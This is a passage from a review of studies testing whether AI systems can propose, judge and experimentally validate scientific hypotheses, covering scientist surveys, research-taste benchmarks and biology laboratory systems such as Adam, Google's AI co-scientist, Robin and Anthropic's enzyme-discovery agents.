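Greater variety did not restore the missing null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues suggest that reasoning may help models propose them, but the reasoning models in their sample were among those that proposed the fewest.

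They also built a simulation to show why similar ideas and methods could harm a field. If *n* studies address the same question, the expected squared error of their average is

B² + σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*,

where B is a bias that all the studies share, σ is the typical random error of one study and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different studies. Only the last term shrinks as the number of studies grows. If ρ is 0.2, even a million studies reduce random error no more than five independent ones would.

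In the simulation, a field learns most when AI does some of the research but not all of it. This result depends on Bao and colleagues' assumptions that moving from human to fully automated research would raise ρ from 0.01 to 0.20 and the share of null results that stay hidden from 75% to 85%. They chose these numbers as illustrations and did not estimate them from data. The simulation therefore explains how relying on AI could make a field's errors more alike, but it is not evidence that this is happening.

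### Which hypotheses scientists wanted to pursue

The scientists preferred hypotheses that they thought were probably true. Bao and colleagues compared each person's ratings with that person's own average, so that generous raters would not distort the result. An extra point for probability was associated with an extra 0.31 points of willingness to pursue the hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

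That may be a sensible way to choose one's next project but a poor way to find important ideas. King points out that a cautious hypothesis can be likely but unimportant, and recommends also pursuing some radical ones, which can be unlikely but could transform a field if true. Scientists in the survey did not rate importance separately, so we can't tell how many unlikely but important hypotheses they turned down.

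Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more probable and feasible, though less novel. This could be a bias towards familiar ideas, but it may also reflect evidence. The scientists had usually finished testing their own hypotheses, and if the results were favourable, they had evidence for similar ones. The preference remained after Bao and colleagues controlled for the probability ratings, which suggests that familiarity explains at least some of it.

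Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, even though they rated them about as novel, feasible and probable as junior scientists did. Bao and colleagues see this as reluctance towards AI ideas. The effect is small, with a gap of about 0.16 points on the seven-point scale between the least and most cited scientists in a field. It might also have little to do with AI, because senior scientists may already have enough projects of their own. The survey would have needed to include some human hypotheses to separate the two explanations.

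Social scientists gave the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, though the differences between fields were small. Medical scientists were the most willing to pursue the hypotheses, but among the least cited third of scientists, willingness did not differ significantly between fields. Bao and colleagues think the low ratings may reflect the number of competing theories in social science, because a hypothesis that makes sense under one theory can look wrong to a scientist who prefers another. However, they have not established that scientists in different fields use the rating scales in the same way.

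The scientists rated only AI hypotheses and knew that AI had written them, so their ratings can't show whether they would have preferred hypotheses from other scientists. The study didn't test the hypotheses, so the ratings also can't show which ones were true. This matters because the Stanford reviewers overrated AI ideas that nobody had yet tried.

### AI judges and a model of scientists' preferences

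Bao and colleagues also asked three AI judges to rate the hypotheses on the same scales the scientists used. The correlation between the judges' ratings and the scientists' was never above 0.35. The scientists gave some hypotheses very low scores, while the judges rated almost everything slightly above the middle of the scale. Telling the judges to use extreme scores where appropriate made little difference.

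In a separate test, two of the judges rated both the AI hypotheses and the authors' own. On novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave averages of 6.67 and 4.36. The judges rated the two groups about equally for feasibility and probability.

The novelty scores alone don't prove that AI judges are biased towards AI ideas. No scientist in the survey rated the human hypotheses, and the human reviewers at Stanford had also found AI ideas more novel. The test may also have put the human hypotheses at a disadvantage. Authors usually write an introduction to lead up to their hypothesis, so the hypothesis will seem less surprising to a judge that has just received a summary of that introduction.

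Bao and colleagues then trained a *reward model*, a model that scores outputs according to human preferences. They took pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated and trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to give the higher score to the one the scientist preferred. If it gives hypotheses *a* and *b* the scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the predicted chance that the scientist prefers *a* is

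1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The training also pushed the scores further apart when the scientist's ratings differed more.

The table shows how often each method picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher, in pairs kept out of the training.

| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
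| New reward model for biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| New reward model for social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best AI judge, comparing the pair directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Same AI judge, scoring each hypothesis separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |

The AI judge could do worse than guessing when it scored hypotheses separately, because it often gave both the same score and ties counted as mistakes. It did much better when it had to choose between them, but swapping their order or rewording the question could change its choice.

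Bao and colleagues point out that their reward models did better than human reviewers, who agreed with one another 61% of the time about which of two conference papers was better. But the tasks were quite different. The reviewers judged whole papers without trying to predict each other's opinions, while the reward models predicted a particular scientist's opinion from a prompt that included that scientist's own hypotheses. Scientists rated hypotheses similar to their own as more probable, more feasible and less novel, so the models may have succeeded partly by detecting that similarity.

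Even so, the result shows that a small model can learn part of what scientists look for in a hypothesis. Bao and colleagues argue that it would be harder to automate how scientific communities revise their standards as a field develops. A reward model trained on today's ratings will also learn today's preferences, including any bias towards familiar ideas. Such a model could already help a scientist shorten a long list of hypotheses, but training one to recognise which hypotheses will prove true would require experimental results, which the survey did not collect.

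## Tests of whether AI can pick promising research

If AI can produce thousands of hypotheses for the cost of one experiment, a scientist contributes more by identifying which one is worth testing than by proposing another. Forecasts of AI progress often include this skill, called research taste, because choosing experiments well saves computing power.

Testing a model's research taste requires some standard of what was worth pursuing. Researchers have used later papers, citation counts, the decisions behind successful papers and expert opinion. These are all proxies for the research's value, and a model with good taste can still do badly on them. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) avoids the problem by describing which of two directions a model prefers, without scoring the choice.

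### Ideas that later papers took up

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, compared two systems that generated research ideas as if it were still June 2023. Both used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One read a starting paper and retrieved others available by then, then identified an open problem and proposed a method. The other received only the name of a topic. Each produced 100 ideas across ten AI topics, and Jiang looked for similar work among 27,589 papers from the next 30 months.

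Software compared the embedding of each idea with those of the later papers and counted a similarity of at least 0.96 as a match. Each paper *p* had an impact score of

h(*p*) = 0.6·c(*p*) + 0.4·v(*p*),

where c is its citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 if not. An idea took the score of its highest-scoring match, or 0 if it had none. An AI judge, Qwen3-32B, separately rated every idea from 1 to 10.

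| Measure | With retrieved papers | Topic name only |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas matching a later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Average impact score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Judge's rating for novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Judge's rating for expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| Judge's rating for feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |
| Judge's overall rating | 7.44 | 7.40 |

The judge rated the two systems almost equally overall, although one's average impact score was 2.5 times the other's. Among the ideas from the system with the higher impact score, those the judge found more novel tended to score lower on later impact (a correlation of −0.29), while those it found more feasible tended to score higher (0.25).

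Jiang attributes this to the judge rewarding ambitious framing. For example, the judge gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for alignment among several agents that was too broad to match any paper, but 7.33 to a specific technical proposal for image generators that anticipated a paper with 53 citations.

Some disagreement would remain even if the judge rated novelty perfectly, because an original idea is further from what most researchers are doing and so is less likely to resemble a paper published soon afterwards. Jiang accepts that the method may therefore undervalue revolutionary ideas, and that a good idea may take longer than 30 months to appear.

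The impact score also depends less on impact than its name suggests. The median idea from the better system scored 0.403, which is what the formula gives a paper that appeared at a leading conference and has hardly any citations. Most of the gap between the systems comes from how many ideas matched anything at all:

0.297 / 0.119 ≈ (0.81 / 0.42) × (0.367 / 0.283) ≈ 1.9 × 1.3,

where the second fraction compares the average scores of the ideas that did match. Reading recent papers would naturally help a system propose something that resembles the next ones.

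Llama's training data ran until December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. Both systems had that advantage, so it does not easily explain the gap between them. Because Jiang included no human ideas, the results can't show whether people would have anticipated later research any better.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, with 624 forecasts across 52 topics. Qwen2.5, an older and smaller model, beat GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 did worse than both. Qwen2.5 made broader forecasts, which may be easier to match, but the team could not tell how much this contributed to the result.

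### Papers that gathered citations

For *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), models had to choose between existing projects instead of proposing new ones. Mahajan and colleagues collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations. They kept the 38 that proposed better training methods for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and ranked them by *citation velocity*, the rate at which they gained citations over their first 15 months. This is the slope *b* in

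citations(*t*) = *a* + *bt*.

A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results. The model under test then compared the ideas in pairs and recommended one from each pair. Mahajan and colleagues turned these choices into a ranking with Elo, the chess rating system, and measured its correlation with the ranking by citation velocity.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly, even when prompted to predict only citation velocity. Longer summaries of the methods helped little. Gemini reached a correlation of 0.525 when it received each paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results. Mahajan and colleagues treat that correlation as a rough minimum for superhuman taste and conclude that the models do not have it. They are rightly more cautious about whether the models are worse than people. With only 38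 papers, a correlation below about 0.32 is hard to tell from zero, so the test could easily miss a modest amount of taste.

The first commenter on the results asked whether a human researcher could score well on this test, and Mahajan and colleagues agreed that the lack of a human comparison was a key weakness. Another commenter pointed to studies of peer review in which reviewers' scores separated weak papers from average ones but hardly predicted citations among accepted papers. The test had already removed most weak papers by requiring 20 citations. The same commenter noted that authors predict the citations of their own papers better than reviewers do, so the knowledge needed for the prediction may not be in the text.

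Citations also reflect an author's fame and access to computing power. And because every paper in the test had worked well enough to publish, a high score wouldn't show that a model can recognise an idea that will fail, which is where the Stanford reviewers went wrong. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) instead trains small models to predict which of two ideas scored higher on the same benchmark. Benchmark scores are closer than citations to a measure of whether an idea works, but this test is possible only in fields with shared benchmarks.

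### Decisions behind successful papers

In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Stanford team, tested whether an AI agent would make the same decisions as the researchers behind 152 papers. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected all 152 for talks in 2026. For each paper, the agent received a broad direction, such as "Agent Safety", and summaries of the work that paper cited, and then proposed ideas. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data ended before the papers appeared.

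A language model broke the idea of each published paper into a checklist of specific elements, which people then corrected. An AI judge gave the agent's idea 1 point for each element it contained, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a missing element. The overall score weighted the research problem at 20%, the gap in earlier work at 25%, the motivation at 25% and the method at 30%.

The agent averaged 0.15 over all its ideas and 0.29 for its best idea per paper. But Si and colleagues chose each paper's best idea afterwards, using the same checklist, so the higher score doesn't show that the agent could have picked it out. Those best ideas fully matched 42% of the elements for the problem, 16% for the gap, and 12% each for the motivation and the method. Scores rose when the agent received a narrower direction.

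An agent can score low even if its ideas are as good as the published ones, because each paper records only one answer to a question that may have many good ones. Suppose a direction contains three sensible problems, each with thirty sensible methods. A second expert choosing at random would pick the same problem a third of the time, but the same problem and method only once in 90 attempts. Even an idea that improved on the published method would lose marks for being different. The researchers had probably also revised the published ideas as results came in, as happened in the eight projects that Li and Chen traced, while the agent had no results to learn from.

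Si and colleagues did not give the same task to other researchers, but Zhong and colleagues provide a rough human comparison. They measured how often papers from 2026 matched one another, and how often AI proposals based on the literature up to 2025 matched those papers. The table gives their results for research on automating research.

| Share of 2026 papers matched on | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
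|---|---|---|---|---|
| By other 2026 papers | 19.1% | 38.3% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| By Llama 4 Scout, free choice of topic | 7.0% | 15.0% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| By DeepSeek-V4-Flash, assigned topics | 3.4% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

People also agree on problems far more often than on approaches, so the same pattern in the agent's ideas is partly to be expected. But the AI proposals matched human papers much less often than the papers matched one another. Across six models and four research areas, the proposals scored about 18% of the human level on a measure that gives more weight to rarer matches.

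The comparison favoured people in two ways. Someone publishing in August 2026 could draw on months of work that the AI could not read, and each area had between 1,136 and 5,188 human papers but only 300 proposals from each model and method. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of the second difference by having two models write as many proposals as there were papers, but matching levelled off well below the human level.

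Matching human papers was a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest rating from expert reviewers, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got 46.9, close to the 49.5 for published papers.

Zhong and colleagues also asked whether the proposals that matched no paper were good ideas that people had overlooked. Reviewers gave these proposals 46.6 for expected success and the matching proposals 54.2, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched ones were weaker. But the overall ratings hardly differed, at 37.9 and 39.2. Reviewers correctly guessed that AI had written the text in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals, so a dislike of AI work could have affected their scores. Nobody carried out the proposals, and the Stanford trials give little reason to trust reviewers' predictions of success.

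### Models and researchers on the same choices

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares its Claude models with the company's own researchers on decisions from real work. Anthropic examined sessions from early 2026 in which researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

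Anthropic says plainly that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because it chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a share *p* of all decisions are like those in the first group and the rest are like those in the second, a model with these results would win

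0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

of the time, which is more than half only if *p* is above 0.68. The model would therefore come out ahead only if researchers took a detour at more than two-thirds of their decisions.

The judge had the outcome of the researcher's step but had to predict the outcome of the model's. It might also have favoured suggestions from other Claude models, though its verdicts on the strong moments show it did not always do so. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that newer models are better at avoiding a wrong turn within an investigation. Anthropic reports that Claude still has large gaps in choosing what to investigate, which is a different skill.

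*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a newer test that covers whole projects. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first, the researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, they agreed on 68% of the judgments in which they had strong confidence. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

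The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Almost all the others scored close to chance, including strong models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the test had so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points, but Fable 5 still seems to do worse than the researchers. This is consistent with the survey by Bao and colleagues, in which AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists.

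The correct answers in this test are researchers' opinions, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Some of those opinions were unreliable, at least initially. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and traced 17% of disagreements to someone misreading the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which only experiments could settle.

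Part of the models' weakness may be easy to fix. They often focused on how well each proposal answered its particular question, even though the instructions said not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. Training could also raise scores, but one of the creators of *TASTE* said in an online discussion of it that it was unclear whether improvement on one such test would carry over to others.

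In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered two AI proposals in a real selection round for research projects, without telling the selectors that AI had written them. The team had picked these two as the best of 40 proposals written by an AI system. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Two proposals are too few to show much about AI ideas in general. But people had picked the last-place proposal as one of the best, so human taste was not reliable here either.

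### Looking where people would not

Most of these tests reward agreement with people, so they would miss an idea that is good because people would not have thought of it. Current systems may not produce many such ideas. In the study by Si and colleagues, 78% of the agent's ideas mainly combined elements of the papers it had received. In a sample the team checked by hand, this was true of 17 of 20 AI ideas and none of the corresponding human ones.

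Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, also combine existing elements, but they look for combinations that make sense and that researchers are unlikely to reach. They extracted the methods from 16,068 papers on language models and grouped them into 273 building blocks, which they call idea atoms. One model learned which atoms tend to occur together in a paper, which gives a coherence score C. Another learned from authors' past work which combinations they are well placed to propose, which gives an availability score A. Artiles and colleagues then ranked all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms by

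F = (1 − β)·z(C) − β·z(A),

where z puts the two scores on a common scale and β controls how strongly the search avoids familiar ideas. They set β to 0.7 and kept the top 300 sets, and Claude Opus 4.7 turned each set into a short proposal.

By a standard measure of diversity, the 300 sets were equivalent to about 225 completely different ideas. The figure was 57 when Claude chose the atoms itself in 300 separate requests, and 198 when it chose all 300 sets together.

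Ten people with postgraduate degrees each rated one idea from each method without knowing its source. The "alien" ideas averaged 4.03 for overall quality, the same as Claude's, while random combinations averaged 3.75 and Gemini's choices 3.68. Each average covers only ten ideas, so the differences mean little. The random combinations' high score is more informative, since it suggests that Claude could make almost any three atoms sound like a reasonable project.

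The methods differed more clearly when the ideas were tested in experiments. An automated system ran small experiments on the same 40 ideas and wrote reports, which an AI judge compared in pairs. On a scale where 1 is the top rank, the alien ideas averaged 0.63, Claude's 0.57, Gemini's 0.50 and the random combinations 0.30.

Artiles and colleagues also rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and checked whether its top 10,000 of 1.14 million combinations appeared in papers from 2025. The table shows how the results changed as the search avoided familiar ideas more strongly.

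| β | Combinations that appeared in 2025 papers | Of these, never used together before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Random choice would have found about 21 combinations, 12 of them new. The system can therefore predict a good deal of what researchers will do next, and a moderate β helps it find more of what is new. The zero in the last row is ambiguous, because a search for ideas that people won't reach should find few that they published a year later, but so would a search that produced nonsense. Artiles and colleagues say that following such ideas for years would give stronger evidence. Two of them co-founded the company that funded the work and that sells research-discovery tools.

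If the method works, a laboratory would have less reason to pay people just because their ideas differ from the AI's. It could direct the AI towards unusual ideas and rank millions of them in minutes, without a person choosing among them. But the method can only recombine concepts already in the literature, and people wrote nearly all the papers it draws on. New concepts would still have to come from people, or from an AI that can invent them.

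## AI hypotheses tested in biology laboratories

Laboratories have tested AI systems' hypotheses on living cells for more than twenty years. Unlike reviewers' opinions, these experiments can show whether a hypothesis was right. The table covers five systems: the robot Adam, Google's AI co-scientist, FutureHouse's Robin, a 2026 system from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, and a large group of Anthropic's Claude agents.

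| System | Who chose the question | Who proposed the hypothesis | Who ran the test | What the test confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam (2009) | People | Adam | The robot, with some checks by hand | 12 of 20 hypotheses about yeast genes |
| AI co-scientist (2025) | People | People first, then the AI | People, before the AI answered | How a piece of DNA spreads between bacterial species |
| Robin (2025) | People | The AI | People | A glaucoma drug helps retinal cells in a dish take up debris |
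| Chalmers (2026) | People chose yeast, and the AI chose questions about it | The AI | The robot Eve | Some new effects of chemicals on yeast growth |
| Claude agents (2026) | People chose the type of enzyme | The AI flagged a pattern | People | Cells copy the pattern into RNA, for an unknown purpose |

### Adam and the missing yeast genes

King and colleagues built Adam to find which genes in baker's yeast make certain enzymes. Biologists knew the yeast must have these enzymes, because the chemical reactions they drive take place in it, but they had not identified the genes.

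Adam worked from a logical model of yeast's chemistry. For each enzyme with no known gene, it looked up genes that make the same enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that a particular yeast gene makes that enzyme. To test it, the robot grew yeast that lacked the gene, with and without chemicals from the affected reactions, and compared its growth with that of normal yeast.

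In *The Automation of Science* (2009), King and colleagues reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no earlier evidence behind them passed the usual test of statistical significance. The team then checked some of the conclusions by hand, including those about three genes for an enzyme that yeast uses to make lysine, a building block of proteins.

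Adam could propose only one kind of hypothesis, using a method that people had written for it. Biologists already guessed at a gene's function by looking for similar genes in other organisms. In a reply published the same year, *Machines Fall Short of Revolutionary Science*, the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams argued that such machines might contribute to routine science but had no way of overturning a field's basic ideas. Adam's results don't contradict that argument, but they do show that a machine can propose new and true hypotheses without great originality, because known methods can fill many of the gaps in biology.

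In 2004, King's team had an earlier version of the robot work out the functions of genes in a part of yeast's chemistry that biologists already understood. The robot chose experiments that would best distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, taking the price of each experiment into account. This cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

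King's next robot, Eve, looked for drugs. It tested part of a library of chemicals, estimated which structures were likely to work and used the estimates to choose what to test next. People chose the diseases and the proteins that the drugs should act on.

### How Google's AI co-scientist works

Adam's successors use language models, so they can propose hypotheses of many kinds. Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), is a group of agents built on the language model Gemini 2.0. A scientist types in a research goal and can add papers, limits and ideas. The agents then work through a cycle:

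1. One agent reads the literature and writes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts.
2. Another reviews them. It searches the web for earlier work, splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each of them.
3. A third groups similar hypotheses together, to avoid duplicates and to find close rivals.
4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. The leading ones get a longer simulated debate.
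5. Another agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or deliberately departing from the best ones. The new versions have to compete with the old.
6. The last agent summarises the faults that reviews keep finding and adds the summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200 points and gains or loses points with each comparison. If hypotheses *a* and *b* have ratings *A* and *B*, the predicted chance that *a* wins is

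1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance.

A high rating shows only that a language model preferred the hypothesis. Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. This is some evidence that the ratings are accurate when the answer is already known, but little evidence that they are accurate for new hypotheses, which even experts judged unreliably in the Stanford trials. The cycle includes no experiments, so the system can refine a false hypothesis for days without encountering evidence against it.

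### The bacterial gene transfer case

José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London ran the best-known test of the co-scientist. They study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of *phages*, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and usually a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. These pieces of DNA can build their own shells but not tails. Biologists had found nearly identical ones in several species of bacteria, which was puzzling because a phage's tail normally fits only a few hosts.

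After years of work, Penadés and Costa's team had found in experiments that the shells can join with tails from different phages, and that the tail determines which species the shells can enter. Before publishing this, the researchers asked the co-scientist the same question. Within two days it returned five hypotheses and ranked the team's answer first.

Penadés's team had given the AI a page of background and two papers. One was the team's own 2023 paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. New Scientist pointed this out in March 2025, and Penadés agreed that the pieces of the answer had already been published, though in different places.

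The 2023 paper did not contain the whole answer. When the researchers wrote it, they thought that the shells could only take tails from phages in the same cell. They later found that the shells could also pick up tails outside the cell. The AI therefore made a real inference, which had taken the researchers some time, but it was a short step from what the AI had read. The AI may just have ignored a limit that the researchers had assumed.

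The researchers also wrote the question after they knew the answer. Even if they tried to avoid hints, they knew which facts were relevant and that the problem had a solution, both of which somebody facing it for the first time would have had to find out.

The AI's other four hypotheses may be better evidence of what it can add. Penadés told the BBC that all four made sense, and that his team was now working on one it had never considered.

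In a second test, the AI's suggestions came before the experiment. Researchers at Stanford asked the co-scientist for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It suggested three types of drug, and two of them reduced signs of scarring in human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. But Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to act against scarring. The experiment supported the AI's suggestions but did not show that people had needed an AI to come up with them.

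### How Robin works

Robin comes from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. It differs from the co-scientist mainly in revising its hypotheses after seeing experimental data. Ghareeb and colleagues described it in *Robin* (2025) and tested it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people.

People gave Robin the name of the disease. Robin wrote questions about the disease and sent them to an agent that searches the literature. It used the answers to propose ten possible causes, each with a laboratory test. An AI judge compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked proposal was to strengthen the retina's support cells, which normally engulf and clear away debris.

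Robin next proposed 30 drugs that might do this. A second literature agent wrote a longer report on each drug, and the judge ranked them in the same way. Researchers then tested some of the leading candidates on human retinal cells. A data-analysis agent analyzed the measurements in several independent runs, and Robin combined the results. Y-27632, a compound that blocks the ROCK family of proteins, increased how much the cells engulfed.

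Robin then suggested measuring which genes the compound had affected. That experiment showed more activity in *ABCA1*, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, which gave the researchers a possible explanation for the compound's effect. Robin also used the first results to propose more drugs, including ripasudil, a ROCK blocker that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil worked in the same cells.

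Ghareeb and colleagues state that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for this disease. But scientists had already studied ROCK blockers in other eye conditions, so the new part was connecting a known drug to a different disease, much as Swanson connected fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome. The idea could prove as useful as a more original one, but only tests in patients can show whether it works, because cells in a dish can respond to many drugs that do nothing for the disease.

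Besides doing the laboratory work, people chose the disease, turned Robin's outlines into detailed procedures and wrote the expert instructions that the data-analysis agent needed to be reliable. Robin proposed the hypotheses and interpreted the results. Its success is therefore good evidence that AI can carry an idea through a round of testing and revision, but not that it could have run the project without biologists.

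### The Chalmers system

King's group has since combined the two approaches. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how researchers at Chalmers added language models and automated reasoning to Eve and used it to study yeast. They supplied the yeast's genome, a description of its chemistry and the results of earlier studies.

The loop begins when a program searches this material for patterns it can state as logical rules. Language-model agents turn the rules into hypotheses and plan experiments that the equipment can carry out. Eve grows the yeast, and instruments measure its growth and chemical contents. The agents then evaluate the results and revise the hypotheses. The logical rules serve as a check on the language models, which write fluently about biology but can produce claims that do not fit together.

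Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues reported in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026) that spermine, which slows yeast growth at high doses, had a stronger effect with glutamate than the two would produce separately. They also found that aminoadipate, a chemical yeast makes while producing lysine, partly protected the cells from formic acid.

These are small findings about one of the best-studied organisms in biology, and the university's announcement doesn't include how many hypotheses were tested or confirmed. Without that count, it is hard to tell whether a few successes reflect good judgment or luck, since two confirmed hypotheses would be much weaker evidence of judgment out of two hundred than out of three. Adam's 12 out of 20 is more informative in this respect, although Adam's hypotheses were all of one simple kind.

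The new system is more autonomous than Adam. According to Wik, it can identify promising questions about yeast on its own, which fits level 4 on King's scale of autonomy. King leaves people to set research priorities, interpret the wider significance of results and provide ethical oversight. He and his co-author Ievgeniia Tiukova expect such systems to supplement scientists' work for now by taking over routine cycles of proposing and testing hypotheses. Those cycles would already cover a good share of the hypotheses that working biologists propose.

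### How slow experiments limit learning

An AI that sees the test results for its hypotheses could learn which kinds tend to hold up, and how fast it learns depends on how quickly the results arrive. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) compare biology with mathematics and program search, where a computer can often check an answer as soon as an AI produces it. A biological test is slow and expensive, and its result may settle only part of the question.

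Suppose an AI can pick the better of two hypotheses with probability *p*. The number of pairs that a laboratory must test to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from guessing, at the usual 5% level of significance, is about

*n* = (0.98 + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)².

If *p* is 0.6, *n* is about 194 pairs. A computer that tests one pair a minute would finish in just over three hours, while a laboratory that tests 20 pairs every two months would need about 20 months. If *p* is only 0.55, *n* rises to about 780, which would take the laboratory more than six years, and the AI it set out to evaluate would be long out of date by then.

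Robots help by running many experiments at once. Adam could start more than a thousand a day, but each could last up to five days, and a robot cannot make yeast grow faster. Running experiments in parallel also doesn't help when a hypothesis depends on the result of the previous experiment. Robin's project took about two and a half months from start to paper and included only two rounds of drug candidates.

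Training an AI on the fastest tests may also teach it the wrong thing. Retinal cells respond to a drug within days, whereas macular degeneration develops over years. An AI trained on the cell results would learn to find drugs that work on cells. To learn which of those drugs help patients, it would need results from clinical trials, which arrive slowly and in small numbers.

None of this guarantees people a lasting advantage, because human scientists learn from the same slow experiments. A scientist sees one laboratory's results in detail over a career, while an AI could learn from the records of thousands of laboratories. It could also choose the experiments that would teach it most, as King's robot did in 2004. Slow feedback mainly limits how fast AI can improve from its current level. People keep an advantage where they know things that no record contains, such as experiments that failed.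 Bao and colleagues think AI proposes so few null hypotheses because these failures are missing from the records.

### What Anthropic's agents found

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a search that avoided part of this problem by using existing data. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as the work of Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

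The fullest account is *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues. They studied reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists already use in many laboratory techniques. Databases hold the genetic sequences of vast numbers of these enzymes, most of which nobody has examined closely. Ordinary software can sort the sequences, but only by features people specified in advance. A human expert may notice something unexpected but cannot read billions of sequences. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could notice unexpected features at that scale.

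The search used 949 agent sessions and took 21.5 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) states that the agents gathered about 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on 20 of them. One agent was looking at the DNA beside an unusual enzyme from a phage when it noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats. According to *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), a Chinese newspaper, the agent then compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and submitted the find for people to review.

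Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene beside it and the repeats, which are each about 200 DNA letters long. The enzyme was already known, but the arrangement attracted attention because it resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Scientists also first noticed CRISPR as a row of odd repeats.

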